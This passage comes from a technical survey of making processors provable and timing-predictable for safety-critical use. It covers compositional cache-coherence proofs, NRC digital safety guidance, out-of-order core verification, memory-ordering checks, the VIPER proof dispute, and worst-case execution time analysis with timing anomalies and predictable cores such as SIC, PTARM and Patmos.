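Both the fractal proof and Neo constrain the protocol as a whole. A company that combines processors and graphics chips from different teams may want a different protocol for each part. Beu and colleagues allow this with manager-client pairing, a framework that restricts how the protocols communicate with each other. A manager, such as a directory, keeps track of permissions, and a client, such as a private cache, holds them. To join two levels, the designer pairs the manager of the lower group with a client in the upper protocol, and that client represents the whole lower group.

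Suppose a core in one group wants to write to a block that another group has modified:

1. The core's cache asks its manager for permission to write.
2. The manager checks with its paired client, finds that the group does not have permission, and puts the request on hold.
3. The paired client requests permission from the upper manager, as an ordinary cache would.
4. The upper manager contacts the client that represents the other group. That group's own manager invalidates its copies and collects the latest data.
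5. The data and permission travel back through the same managers and clients, and the core can write.

Neither group depends on how the other works internally. The framework allows protocols to communicate only through a small standard interface, which lets one level check permissions, acquire them or revoke them. Beu and colleagues give a written proof that joining two verified protocols this way preserves the single-writer rule, delivers the latest data and cannot cause deadlock. The combination has the same interfaces as a single protocol, so a designer can treat it as one and attach another level. By induction, the proof extends to hierarchies of any depth.

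This saves a great deal of checking because engineers can verify each protocol separately, so the total time is only the sum of the separate times. Beu and colleagues combined the directory and broadcast protocols and tried to check every state of the combination. With four clients in each protocol, that check had not finished after 80 days. Based on the times in the table, checking the two protocols separately takes less than six minutes.

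The induction extends the proof to more levels but not to more caches within a level. If one group has 30 caches, someone still has to prove its protocol for 30 caches. Fractal protocols could fill that gap, since Beu and colleagues note that a verified fractal protocol could serve as one component if it used the standard interface.

In Beu and colleagues' design, a request between groups has to pass through the managers and clients on the way, which rules out the same kind of direct reply that fractal protocols gave up. The slowdown could therefore be similar, but they measured checking times and not speed. The design also slightly reduced capacity. To adapt the existing broadcast protocol without changing its states or messages, they used one of its client positions to stand in for the outside world, so a protocol verified for four clients could serve only three caches.

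### Relying on disciplined software

DeNovo, a protocol from the University of Illinois, removes many of the races from the hardware by requiring programs to be written in a language that forbids data races and guarantees deterministic results. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location without synchronising and at least one of them writes.

With that guarantee, a cache can keep an outdated copy until the next synchronisation point, because no correct program will read it before then. At that point, the core discards any copies that might be out of date. A core that writes to a block registers itself in the shared cache, so later readers can find the new value. Writers do not have to invalidate other caches' copies, which eliminates many of the transient states that MESI needs.

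Komuravelli, Adve and Chou (2014), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Hardware Cache Coherence and Some Implications*, used Murphi to compare DeNovo with a publicly available, state-of-the-art implementation of MESI. To their surprise, they found six bugs in the MESI implementation, most of which were hard to analyse and took several days to fix. The three bugs they found in DeNovo were relatively easy to fix. After the fixes, MESI had 15 times as many reachable states as DeNovo and took 20 times as long to check.

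DeNovo had fewer bugs although it was the less mature protocol, but one implementation of each is too little to support a general claim about bug rates. The state counts are better evidence because they directly measure what the model checker had to search, though only for a very small system with two cores and one address. The limit of one address may matter little, since Beu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a single block is enough to verify a coherence protocol. The limit of two cores matters more, because DeNovo makes the small system less work to check, but this result does not extend to a larger chip.

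Komuravelli (2011), in *Verification and Performance of the DeNovo cache coherence protocol*, reports that testing and simulation had missed all three DeNovo bugs. Each was a mistake in translating the high-level description into the implementation. The other methods can miss such mistakes too, because an inductive proof about an abstract protocol cannot catch errors engineers make when turning it into a circuit.

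In Komuravelli's tests, DeNovo did not make programs slower, and for some it cut the time spent waiting for memory by up to 67% and network traffic by up to 70% compared with MESI. The drawback is that programs in standard languages cannot use it. A later version allowed some nondeterminism but still needed the compiler to identify certain memory accesses.

*Neat* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2021) is designed to avoid that drawback. It relies on the rule in languages such as C++ that programmers must avoid data races, so it needs no special language or annotations. Each block in a private cache is basically valid or invalid, and the hardware has no coherence directory and no messages between cores. A core discards the blocks in its private cache when its thread begins a synchronised section, and writes its changes back to the shared cache when the section ends. Discarding everything would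 be slow, so the full protocol also records which blocks other cores have written and lets the core keep the rest.

Neat was about a tenth as complex to verify in Murphi as MESI. The models again had two cores, with up to two cache lines and two bytes per line. In simulations on standard benchmarks and three server programs, Neat's speed and energy use were comparable to MESI's. Neat was faster when cores wrote to different parts of the same cache line, because only MESI treats this as a conflict.

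Neat gives up the single-writer rule. A core can write to a block while another core still has a readable old copy, so a program with a data race may get an outdated value. *Multicore memory system architectures for programmability and verifiability*, a dissertation at Purdue University, lists unintended data races among the mistakes parallel programmers tend to make. Neat and DeNovo make the hardware easier to prove correct partly by requiring the software to meet a condition, which someone still has to ensure.

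### Commercial chips and later open designs

There seems to be no public record of a commercial chip that uses Fractal Coherence, PVCoherence, manager-client pairing, DeNovo or Neat. The research papers support their claims with models and simulations. Companies publish little about their coherence protocols, so some may use these designs privately.

*Design and Verification of a Multichip Coherence Protocol*, by Ikram, Akkawi and colleagues, describes how the chip company Cavium developed a protocol to connect several chips. The team wrote the specification as tables of states and transitions, and used formal tools and simulation from early design through maintenance. They found a number of design bugs and missing features. This shows that a commercial team can make formal verification part of protocol design, but it is not evidence that the team gave up features to get a proof for any number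 of cores.

Some commercial systems have had similar structures for other reasons. HP's Superdome servers joined an existing protocol within each group of processors to a separate directory protocol between groups. Beu and colleagues say this let HP use commodity parts and limit broadcasts. Graphics processors also use a simpler protocol than MESI, in which each core discards its own old copies at synchronisation points, as in DeNovo and Neat. Neither example shows a manufacturer choosing a protocol because it was easier to prove.

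Other researchers have tried to keep the performance features and automate the difficult work. *HieraGen* (Oswald, Nagarajan and Sorin, 2020) presents a tool that combines protocols into a hierarchy and determines how to handle concurrent requests. The team used a model checker to check all the protocols it generated, which had dozens of states and hundreds of transitions. *Hemiola* (2022) restricts the language designers use to write protocols. In any protocol written in that language, concurrent transactions have the same result as if they had run one at a time, and the designer can rely on this in the rest of the proof.

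BedRock, Wyse's protocol for the open-source BlackParrot processor, is a more recent example of simplifying the protocol itself. The directory controls every change of state, except that a cache can change a block from exclusive to modified without a request to the directory. BedRock has no transient coherence states, and it omits the upgrade request because that message causes a race. A cache that wants to write to a shared block sends an ordinary write request instead, and the directory can still grant permission without sending the data if the cache has kept its copy.

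BedRock prevents other races by combining commands. When a cache must change a block's state, send the data to another cache and write it back to memory, the directory puts all three instructions in one message, so they cannot arrive in the wrong order. The protocol can therefore run on a network that does not preserve the order of messages. Two decades earlier, in *Formal Verification and its Impact on the Snooping versus Directory Protocol Debate*, Martin had recommended this kind of independence from the network to make formal verification easier.

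To avoid deadlock, BedRock divides messages into requests, commands, data transfers between caches, and responses, in rising order of priority. A message can trigger only messages of higher priority, and responses trigger none, so messages cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle.

Wyse chose to make BedRock less complex rather than have it handle as many requests as possible at once, and recommends it for small and medium-sized multicore processors. He checked its MESI version with a variant of Murphi. This kind of check covers only systems with the number of caches in the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the protocol works in larger ones.

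## Choosing the core for the safety-critical part

Most of what a large chip does has no bearing on safety. A designer who cannot make the whole chip checkable can put the safety-critical functions in a small part and check that part thoroughly. The rest can then be as fast and complicated as customers want, as long as it cannot interfere with the small part.

### Where to draw the line

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to set out in detail how to make this division, because nuclear plants have been replacing analog controls with digital ones. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is the current guidance for staff reviewing such systems. It covers whole control systems, but much of it applies equally well to the parts of a single chip.

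The NRC sorts equipment mainly by what would happen if it failed. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a more rigorous analysis than the chiller that cools the control room. If the chiller fails, operators can manage the temperature in other ways and, if necessary, shut down the plant.

Connections can move equipment into a stricter category. If a system connects to others, reviewers should assess it by the methods suited to the most safety-significant of them. If a shutdown signal can reach its final device only through ordinary control equipment, everything on that path belongs in the top category. The NRC also warns that shared networks, controllers and power supplies make it harder to work out what a failure would affect.

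On a chip, a shared bus, cache or memory controller causes the same trouble, because it enters the cone of influence of the safety properties. If a braking controller shares a cache with a video processor, a proof about the controller has to cover everything the video processor might do to that cache. Giving the controller its own memory takes more chip area but removes the video processor from the proof.

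### Simple enough to test completely

Nuclear plants have redundant copies of their safety systems to protect against random hardware faults. A design bug can disable all the copies at once, as it can with cores in lockstep. The NRC calls this a common-cause failure. An applicant has to show that the plant can prevent or withstand such a failure, or that the failure adds little risk. Often this means installing a second system of a different design.

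An applicant can avoid this further analysis by testing the device completely. The tests must cover:

- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of them, including out-of-range values for analog inputs;
- every logic path that the device can execute;
- every transition between its modes of operation.

The applicant must check every output in every case against an expected result set in advance, and the tested device must accurately represent the installed one. The tests can leave out unused inputs if the system can force them to a defined safe state.

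A digital circuit's current state holds everything it retains about earlier inputs, so testing every input in every state, and checking both the output and the next state, covers input sequences of any length. A circuit that shuts down a reactor when any two of four sensors give an alarm has only 16 input combinations and needs no memory, so it is easy to test completely.

No ordinary processor comes close to meeting this standard. The general-purpose registers of a basic 32-bit RISC-V core hold 992 bits, which have more than 10^298 combinations, before counting the pipeline or the program in memory. The NRC observes that engineers cannot fully test digital control systems, except for a few with relatively simple designs. Fixed logic used in place of the processor also has to be small, because the NRC's definition of software includes logic written in a hardware description language.

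Under the guidance, an applicant can also use different designs within the system, or propose another method and justify it technically. A formal proof of a small core might qualify as such a method, but the applicant would have to persuade the reviewers. If a safety function needs a programmable processor, the designer therefore has to look for a core that someone can realistically prove correct.

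### What an out-of-order core adds

Suppose a program loads a value from memory into register X1, adds 1 to X1 and puts the result in X2, then puts the sum of X3 and X4 in X1. The load may take hundreds of cycles. A simple in-order core waits for it before doing the two additions. An out-of-order core can do the second addition at once, because that addition does not need the loaded value, but it must ensure that the first addition uses the loaded value and not the new sum.

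Register renaming solves this problem. The core has a large pool of physical registers and a table that records which one currently stands for X1. The load gets one physical register and the second addition gets another, so both values of X1 can exist at the same time. A reorder buffer tracks the original program order and makes results permanent only in that order, so the program behaves as if its instructions had run one at a time.

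The core also uses speculation, which means it predicts which way each branch will go and executes instructions from the predicted path before it has computed the branch's actual outcome. If the prediction was wrong, the core has to discard those instructions and restore the table to its earlier contents.

In an out-of-order core, getting the right operands to an instruction depends on the renaming table, the list of free physical registers, the reorder buffer and every unresolved branch. A proof needs helper statements that relate these to each other, for example that no physical register is both free and in use. Lungu's five-stage processor held at most five instructions, in a fixed order. The FM9801, a research processor from the late 1990s, could have 15 in progress, 12 of them speculative, and could start up to three at once. Commercial cores now have hundreds of instructions in progress.

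### Comparing the proof effort

Even without reordering, the effort can rise quickly. *Integrating Formal Verification into an Advanced Computer Architecture Course* (Velev, 2003) describes a course in which students with no background in formal methods designed processors and proved them correct. In a technique called flushing, the proof tool starts the processor in an arbitrary state, runs it for one cycle, then lets the instructions in the pipeline finish without fetching more. It compares the result with that of a simple processor like Lungu's abstract one. Because the starting state is arbitrary, a successful check of one cycle extends by induction to any number of cycles.

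| Processor | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| Five-stage pipeline, one instruction per cycle | 1.5 seconds |
| The same, with exceptions and branch prediction | 7 seconds |
| Five-stage pipeline, up to two instructions per cycle | 10 minutes |

Starting two instructions per cycle made the proof take 400 times as long as it did for the basic pipeline. None of the three processors reordered instructions. The proof times are short partly because the students' models, like Lungu's, left out the arithmetic. The students' models also left out the width of the data and the memories' internals, so the times measure only how hard the control logic was to verify on 2003 computers.

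For the FM9801, people had to do much more of the work. Its designers wrote the specifications in a month, then spent most of the roughly 15 person-month project on the proof, using a theorem prover. The hardest part was finding the helper statements, which they did by studying the design themselves. They also found 14 bugs that simulation had missed, including one that appeared only when seven instructions ran with particular timing and an unusual memory delay.

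The proof effort grew roughly in proportion to the design. For two simpler machines and the FM9801, the proof files were about 10 to 14 times as long as the machine's description, with no clear upward trend. However, the FM9801 proof covered only a model of the processor's organisation, did not rule out deadlock, and assumed that any program that modified its own instructions emptied the pipeline first.

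Companies rarely have enough specialists for proofs like this. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that relies more on computing power. The tool starts with an empty pipeline, feeds in arbitrary instructions, then checks whether one more instruction changes the registers as Arm's manual requires. Engineers run a separate check for each class of instruction and spread the work over hundreds of machines. They generate the specification automatically from the manual, so the main work for a new core is writing code that extracts the register values from the design at the right moment.

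Arm used this method on eight processors, from three-stage microcontrollers to out-of-order cores. After two minutes of computing, it exposed a bug that took at least five instructions to trigger in a core that could start two instructions at a time. It also exposed a bug in an out-of-order core that could not yet execute loads and stores. That bug appeared only when no physical registers were free.

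Reid and colleagues found the method simpler to apply to out-of-order cores than to in-order ones. An out-of-order core has one place, the reorder buffer, where results take effect in program order, so engineers know where to look. Arm's in-order cores had various mechanisms scattered across the design that let slow instructions finish late. A core labelled "in-order" may therefore be awkward to check if it has many such exceptions. For a safety-critical part, a designer should prefer a core in which every instruction takes effect at a single, well-defined point.

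This does not make out-of-order cores easier to prove correct. Arm used only bounded model checking, and Reid and colleagues say that a proof for every sequence would need helper statements about the processor, as the FM9801 proof did. Arm left the floating-point units and the memory system to other methods. A complete check of a core would also have to cover exceptions, instruction fetch and memory management.

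### The order of memory accesses

When several cores share memory, one core's reordering can become visible to another. Suppose locations A and B both contain 0, and one core loads A and then B. A second core stores 1 in B and then 1 in A. If the first core loads B early, the following can happen:

1. The first core loads B and gets 0.
2. The second core stores 1 in B, then 1 in A.
3. The first core loads A and gets 1.

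The first core now has the new A and the old B. This could not have happened if both cores had performed their accesses in program order. A memory consistency model defines which results a program's memory accesses may produce, and the strictest common model forbids this one. A core that follows that model can still load B early, but it must discard the value and load B again if another core writes to B in the meantime.

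Ravi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report in *QED* that earlier proofs about this behaviour did not cover modern out-of-order cores. Some tools checked short test programs under every possible ordering, but the most thorough set of tests did not scale in practice beyond seven instructions across all threads. Other methods covered programs of any length but handled only in-order cores. A modern core may have a hundred memory instructions in progress at once, which could in principle occur in 100! orders.

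QED reduces the problem to checking pairs. If the model requires A before B and B before C, a core that puts C before A must violate the required order of A and B or of B and C, so it is enough to check every type of pair that the model orders directly. Only the arrival time of messages from other cores matters, because the hardware responds the same way whichever core sent them. This makes the analysis independent of the number of cores, as the abstract core does in the coherence proofs.

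For each pair, the tool lists the possible orders of the two instructions and the messages that can come between them. It then tries to move the instructions back into program order without changing any value. In the example, it cannot move the load of B after the load of A, because B's value changed in between. The tool turns these cases into questions about the hardware, such as whether the core discards an early load when it receives a message that the data has changed. The strictest model needed 24 sets of cases and RISC-V's more relaxed model needed 112, regardless of how many instructions were in progress.

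Ravi and colleagues automated only this first stage. They answered the questions for one rule, about two loads from the same address, by manually inspecting BOOM, an open out-of-order core. They also assumed that the coherence protocol and the logic for renaming and branches were correct. QED removes the limit of seven instructions from the analysis of possible orders, but nobody has yet used it to prove the memory ordering of a complete out-of-order core. An in-order core that finishes each memory access before starting the next avoids most of this work.

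### Secrets that leak through speculation

A core can compute every result correctly and still leak a secret. When it mispredicts a branch, it discards the results of the instructions it ran speculatively, but data they loaded may remain in the cache. If a password affected which data they loaded, another program may be able to infer part of the password by timing its own memory accesses. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, worked this way.

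An engineer can rule out such leaks by modelling two copies of the core that run the same program with different secrets, and proving that an observer would see the same timing from both. The second copy doubles the number of stored bits, which squares the number of combinations of values they can hold. The proof also needs a precise list of what the hardware is allowed to reveal, such as the addresses a program uses, and software must accept those disclosures.

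In 2023, researchers used the LeaVe tool to prove guarantees of this kind for three small in-order RISC-V cores, DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex. A later method, contract shadow logic, extended the work to out-of-order designs. It uses knowledge of how such processors operate to simplify the comparison, and it found attacks on insecure designs and produced complete proofs for some secure ones. A proof is therefore still possible for a core that speculates, but it has to cover an additional property.

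### Whether simpler cores have fewer bugs

There is some evidence that simpler cores contain fewer bugs. Velev cites an Intel engineer's report that the company detected 350% more bugs in the Pentium 4 than in its predecessor, the Pentium Pro. But both processors are complex, and tests of open cores show a less clear pattern.

In *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced Co-simulation*, Kabylkas, Thorn and colleagues tested two in-order cores, CVA6 and BlackParrot, and the out-of-order BOOM. They compared each core with a reference model after every instruction. They then repeated the tests with Logic Fuzzer, which disturbs the hardware in ways that should change its timing but not its results. For example, it can mark a queue as full when it is not, or fill the branch predictor with random addresses.

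Running roughly 350 test programs on each core revealed six bugs in CVA6, six in BlackParrot and only one in BOOM. Many of the bugs were in functions that every processor needs. CVA6 gave 0 when it divided -1 by 1, and BlackParrot treated signed numbers as unsigned in some divisions. All three cores could already run Linux, and versions of all three had been manufactured.

One of BlackParrot's bugs came from simplifying the pipeline so that it could not pause after decoding an instruction. As a result, the core lost commands if a particular queue was not ready to accept them. The design relied on that queue always having room. Sullerey advises designers to write down and prove this kind of assumption, and doing so was more important here because the pipeline was simple.

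Other fuzzing studies have found bugs in small cores too. In 2024, tests with long random programs exposed 37 new bugs in five of six open RISC-V cores. Three of the six were small designs (PicoRV32, Kronos and VexRiscv), so at least two small cores had bugs. *SymbFuzz* (2025) reports 14 new bugs in designs including CVA6, Rocket, Mor1kx and OpenTitan, a security chip built around the small Ibex core. One was a security vulnerability in OpenTitan.

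The number of bugs a tool finds depends on how many the designers made, how many earlier testing had removed and how well the tool suited the core, so these counts cannot show that simple cores are worse. *Encarsia* describes an experiment in which researchers put known bugs into three open RISC-V cores and ran recent fuzzers on them. The fuzzers failed to reach large sections of the designs and often missed bugs. BOOM may have had more bugs than the one Kabylkas and colleagues found, or its developers may have tested it more thoroughly beforehand.

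The results show that a team cannot assume a core is correct just because it is small. A simple core is easier to prove correct, but simplicity removes few bugs unless someone does the proof. A larger core with years of testing may have fewer bugs today than a small one that nobody has verified, but the small one is still the better starting point if the team has the time and skill to verify it.

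### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

Buyers also need to know what a proof covers, as customers for the British processor VIPER discovered. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses and intended from the start to prove it correct. The designers gave it few registers and no interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work. It simply stopped if it detected an error such as an arithmetic overflow.

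The processor was described at four levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction should do, and the second divided each instruction into steps. The third showed the registers and the units that connected them, and the fourth was the circuit. A complete proof had to show that each lower level correctly implemented the one above it.

Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, proved that the second level implemented the first. She completed only part of the proof for the third level, and the laboratory used simulation and other checks for the rest. Promotional material nevertheless presented VIPER as a processor with a mathematically proven design. Cohn objected, pointing out that a proof connects one description to another and cannot show that a physical chip matches its description or that the top-level description is what users need. Reviewers working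 for NASA later concluded that VIPER had undergone extensive simulation and informal checking but not full formal verification.

The claim that VIPER had been proved led to a commercial dispute without anyone having to find a serious bug in the chip. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on how much of a design someone must prove before calling it proved.

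## Making worst-case execution time computable

A proof like the one planned for VIPER can show that a processor gives the right answer, but not that the answer arrives in time. A brake controller that works out the correct force too late has failed. In a car, a side airbag must react in under 10 milliseconds, and tasks synchronised with the engine's crankshaft in under 45 microseconds (Reineke, 2017, *Challenges for Timing Analysis of Multi-Core Architectures*).

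The worst-case execution time is the longest time a program can take on given hardware. Engineers can rarely find it exactly, because it depends on the inputs, on what the caches hold when the program starts, and on what other programs are doing. So they look for an upper bound, a time the program is guaranteed not to exceed, and reserve that much time for it. If the bound is far too high, they have to buy a faster processor or run fewer programs on the one they have.

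### How static analysis derives a bound

Engineers can run a program many times and record the slowest run, but Hahn (2018), in *On Static Execution-Time Analysis*, points out that there are far too many hardware states to try them all. Static analysis works from the machine code and a model of the processor, without running the program. *Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2007) describes the steps in aiT, a commercial tool:

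1. Split the machine code into blocks of instructions and map the possible jumps between them.
2. Work out the range of values each register can hold, and so which addresses each instruction can access.
3. Find the maximum number of times each loop can repeat.
4. Classify memory accesses as cache hits or misses.
5. Calculate how long each block can take in the pipeline.
6. Find the slowest path through the program.

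Thesing (2004) describes the last step, which turns the program into an integer linear program. If block i takes at most t_i cycles and runs x_i times, the tool maximises the sum of t_i × x_i over all the counts that the jumps and loop limits allow.

Suppose a loop repeats 10 times and each pass takes either 25 or 55 cycles. The tool reports a bound of 550 cycles. If the program can take the slow path only once, the true worst case is 280 cycles, but the tool can use that limit only if it can prove it or an engineer supplies it.

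### Why ordinary hardware loosens the bound

Caches can add much more to the bound than this. Suppose a task makes 1,000 loads, and a cache hit takes 1 cycle and a miss takes 100. At a 5% miss rate, the loads take 950 + 5,000 = 5,950 cycles. If the tool cannot prove that any load will hit, it has to count them all as misses, and the bound is 100,000 cycles.

A scratchpad, a small memory that software manages, could hold the same data and take 2 cycles for every load, so the loads would take exactly 2,000 cycles. The program also has to fill the scratchpad, and copying in 50 blocks at 100 cycles each would add 5,000 cycles, for a total of 7,000. That is slower than the typical run with a cache, but the worst-case bound is about a fourteenth as large.

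A timing-analysis tool can lose track of a cache's contents when the program loads from an address the tool cannot determine, since that load might have replaced any of several blocks. The replacement policy affects how quickly the tool can recover. Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems*, cite earlier research that found replacing the least recently used block to be the most predictable policy, because each access at least establishes which block is now the most recently used. Their own tool did not analyze the data cache, so it counted every data access outside the stack as a 21-cycle miss.

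Branch prediction causes a similar problem. Whether the processor predicts a branch correctly depends on earlier branches, and a wrong prediction can also load unwanted data into the cache.

On a shared bus, the delay also depends on other cores. If four cores take turns using the memory in the example, a miss may have to wait for three other accesses and take 400 cycles. Even if the tool has proved that 950 loads will hit, the bound rises from 5,950 to 20,950 cycles. If the other cores can also evict the task's data from a shared cache, that proof no longer holds, and the bound becomes 400,000 cycles.

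### When a cache hit makes the program slower

A tool can compute a bound on execution time that is too low even if it assumes a miss whenever it cannot tell whether a load will hit. Lundqvist and Stenström (1999) showed this in *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors* and called the effect a timing anomaly. Cassez, Hansen and Olesen (2012), in *What is a Timing Anomaly?*, give the timings for the original example, which has five instructions on an out-of-order processor. A loads a value and B uses it. Separately, D needs the result of C, and E needs the result of D. B and C share an arithmetic unit, which takes the older instruction first if both are ready.

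| Instruction | Finishes at cycle, if A hits | Finishes at cycle, if A misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 7 |
| E | 12 | 11 |

If A hits, B is ready early and goes ahead of C, which delays D and E by a cycle. If A misses, C does not have to wait. With a hit, A finishes eight cycles sooner, but the whole sequence finishes one cycle later. A tool that assumed a miss would report 11 cycles when the worst case is 12.

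For its analysis to be safe on such a processor, the tool has to follow both outcomes of every uncertain access. Twenty uncertain accesses can produce more than a million combinations, although the tool may merge some. Lundqvist and Stenström suggested modifying programs so that anomalies could not occur, which requires changes to the software but not to the processor.

Delays can also grow as they pass through a processor. *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (Rouizi, Asavoae et al., 2025) describes a case on an ordinary in-order pipeline in which a cache miss adds two cycles to one load but delays the end of a four-instruction sequence by five, because the miss changes the order in which later instructions get the memory bus.

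Engineers often calculate a bound for each program running alone, then add the delays that other programs can cause. If a two-cycle delay to a program can lengthen its execution by five cycles, the sum may be too low. Hahn found that researchers usually assumed this method was valid, although it can fail even on simple processors. He developed an analysis that includes these knock-on effects in each program's own bound, so engineers can still analyse the programs separately.

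Choosing an in-order core makes functional correctness easier to prove but does not ensure a good time bound. *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (2010) shows a timing anomaly in the LEON2, a rather simple processor. According to *Formal Semantics of Predictable Pipelines* (2020), even a classic five-stage in-order pipeline has timing anomalies if its bus serves requests in order of arrival.

### Memory with a known delay

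One remedy is to fix the contents of the cache. According to *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018), a particularly simple analysis requires a processor on which every instruction other than a branch takes constant time, and the cache contents either stay fixed or change only when software loads them at known points. Many caches can be locked, which means that software fills them with chosen blocks that the hardware may not replace. The analysis tool can then determine which loads will hit the cache.

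Partitioning a shared cache gives each core its own portion, so no core can evict another's data. The tool must still work out the hits within each portion, but it can ignore the other cores. Splitting a 1-megabyte cache equally among four cores leaves each with 256 kilobytes, even when the other three are idle. How much a task slows down depends on whether its code and data still fit. A locked cache has a similar drawback, because its contents stay fixed when the program moves on to different data.

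Designers can go further and replace the cache with a scratchpad, a fast on-chip memory managed by software. *Influence of Memory Hierarchies on Predictability for Time Constrained Embedded Software* (2007) describes scratchpads as performing comparably to caches while using less energy, but the programmer or compiler has to decide what to put in them and when. Arm sold a core with this kind of memory and no caches, the ARM966E-S. Berg, Engblom and Wilhelm (2004) judged it rather predictable but far from perfect, partly because its memory system was restrictive.

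Designers can give each core a fixed time slot on a shared bus, so that a core's waiting time does not depend on what the others are doing. *Dynamic Priority Queue* (2012) compares this with buses that choose the next core as requests arrive. In its example of two overlapping requests, the tool has to consider only three start times with fixed slots, but a whole range with the other buses. However, fixed slots waste capacity. With four cores and 10-cycle slots, a core that just misses its turn waits almost 40 cycles even if no other core needs the bus. The paper notes that designers rarely use fixed slots because they are inefficient.

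### Restricting a chip bought off the shelf

Companies that buy their processors cannot redesign the pipeline, but they can limit how they use the processor. The most drastic option is to run only one core, which leaves three cores idle on a four-core chip. This removes interference between cores, so the methods for single-core chips apply again.

A less wasteful scheme divides each task into phases. A core copies what it needs into private memory, computes without using any shared resources, and then writes back its results. The cores can compute in parallel, but only one at a time may use the shared connections. The bound on each computing phase's execution time is then the same as if the core were running alone, although cores may have to wait to copy their data.

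Engineers can also turn off individual features, such as branch prediction, if the manufacturer provides a switch, but they still need to know how the remaining hardware behaves. Schoeberl and colleagues observe that timing models of complex processors are usually based on guesses, because manufacturers do not document the timing and researchers have to reverse-engineer it.

### Processors designed for a time bound

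Several research groups have designed processors that avoid these problems. The strictly in-order core, or SIC, keeps an ordinary pipeline but adds two restrictions. It does not fetch past a branch until the branch resolves, and an instruction fetch that misses the cache waits until all earlier instructions have finished their data accesses.

In the SIC processor core, each instruction's progress depends only on the instructions before it. Hahn used this to prove that the pipeline is monotonic, meaning that if every instruction is at least as far along in one state as in another, the same is true after the next cycle. A cache hit therefore can never make the program finish later than a miss would, so when the analysis can't rule out either, it can safely consider only the miss. *Design and Analysis of SIC* (Hahn and Reineke, 2018) reports that this makes timing analysis orders of magnitude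 faster.

Hahn and Reineke also described SIC as suitable for adding up separately calculated delays. Rouizi and colleagues have since shown that delays can still grow on SIC, as they do in the pipeline it is based on, so an engineer may have to allow more time for an extra miss than the miss itself takes. They compared more than 21 million pairs of runs of programs up to five instructions long, which took eight days. They also proved that a hit can never be worse than a miss on SIC.

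Precision-timed (PRET) machines are designed for repeatable timing, meaning that the same instructions with the same data always take the same time. One such design, PTARM, rotates among four threads. Each thread starts an instruction only after its previous one has finished with memory, so the processor needs no branch prediction. PTARM uses scratchpads instead of caches and gives each thread fixed turns at main memory.

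*Patmos*, by Schoeberl, Puffitsch and colleagues, describes a processor of the same name that can start two instructions per cycle, in pairs the compiler chooses in advance. Apart from cache misses, an instruction's time never depends on its operands or on earlier instructions. One cache loads whole functions at a time, and another holds only the stack, whose addresses an analysis tool can easily follow.

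| Design | What it restores | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| SIC | A hit never makes the program finish later | 5–7% more cycles than an ordinary in-order pipeline; clock 1.1% slower |
| One PTARM-style thread | Repeatable timing | 1.72–2.14 times the cycles of that pipeline |
| Core without a pipeline | No overlap between instructions | 1.96–2.53 times the cycles of that pipeline |
| Patmos | Constant instruction times, apart from cache misses | 12% more work per clock cycle than LEON3, a conventional core |

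The first three results come from Hahn, who built the designs on a reprogrammable chip and averaged over many benchmark programs. SIC needed only 0.2% more circuitry. The PTARM result overstates the loss when the machine has enough work, because three other threads can use the cycles that one thread leaves free.

The Patmos comparison is less conclusive. The benchmark fitted entirely in the caches, so it tested the pipeline but not the memory system. The processors also ran on different chips, and LEON3's faster clock gave it the higher total score.

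Even on Patmos, the software can push the bound far above the observed running time. For one task in an autopilot program, the longest observed run took 4,256 cycles. When the tool included only the blocks and repetitions that occurred in the tests, its bound was 4,781, so the hardware model added little. When it had to include every path it could not rule out, the bound rose to 12,883. Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues later found two benchmark programs that ran in about 0.3% and 0.4% of their bounds. Changing the inputs to slow the programs down less than doubled their running times. Both programs had loops or nested branches that forced the tool to assume much work that rarely or never happened.

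Single-path code removes this uncertainty by making the program follow the same path for every input. The compiler converts branches so that the processor goes through both sides and keeps only the result it needs, and it makes every loop run its maximum number of times. On Patmos, one measurement then gives the worst-case time, provided that memory accesses also take fixed times. For the tasks in the autopilot program and a companion fly-by-wire program, this time ranged from 10% below the bound for ordinary code to 7.8 times that bound. The highest ratio came from a navigation task that normally performs only a few of its many possible actions.

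### The case for measuring instead

Schoeberl and colleagues accept that a processor designed for a low worst-case execution time is generally slower on average. They argue that this matters little in a hard real-time system, because the designer must reserve time for the worst case anyway. For such a system, a processor that usually finishes in 6,000 cycles but has a bound of 100,000 is a worse choice than one that always takes 7,000.

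That argument is persuasive for a small control task but less so for software that needs a lot of computing power. SIC is only a few per cent slower than another simple in-order core, but Hahn did not compare it with the large out-of-order cores that a company might otherwise buy, where the gap could be much wider.

Many teams therefore measure execution time by running the task while other programs load the memory as heavily as possible, then adding a safety margin to the slowest time. Probabilistic timing analysis is a more formal version of this method. Engineers fit a statistical distribution to the slowest runs and estimate a time that the task will exceed only with a very small probability, such as one in a billion.

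These methods work on chips that nobody outside the manufacturer can model, but the test runs have to represent the conditions the system will meet in service. If a rare combination of inputs and cache contents never occurs in testing, the estimate may be too low. Some researchers have also proposed changing the hardware to make its timing easier to check, using caches that place or replace data at random so that repeated runs sample the possible delays more fairly.

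Static analysis can also be wrong, because its bounds depend on the accuracy of the tool and the processor model. *WCET analysis of multi-level set-associative instruction caches* (2008) showed that an earlier method for analysing several levels of cache could give unsafe bounds. The tool that Schoeberl and colleagues used failed to produce a bound for seven benchmark programs, and two more had invalid loop limits, leaving 16 with results.

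### Multicore chips in aircraft and cars

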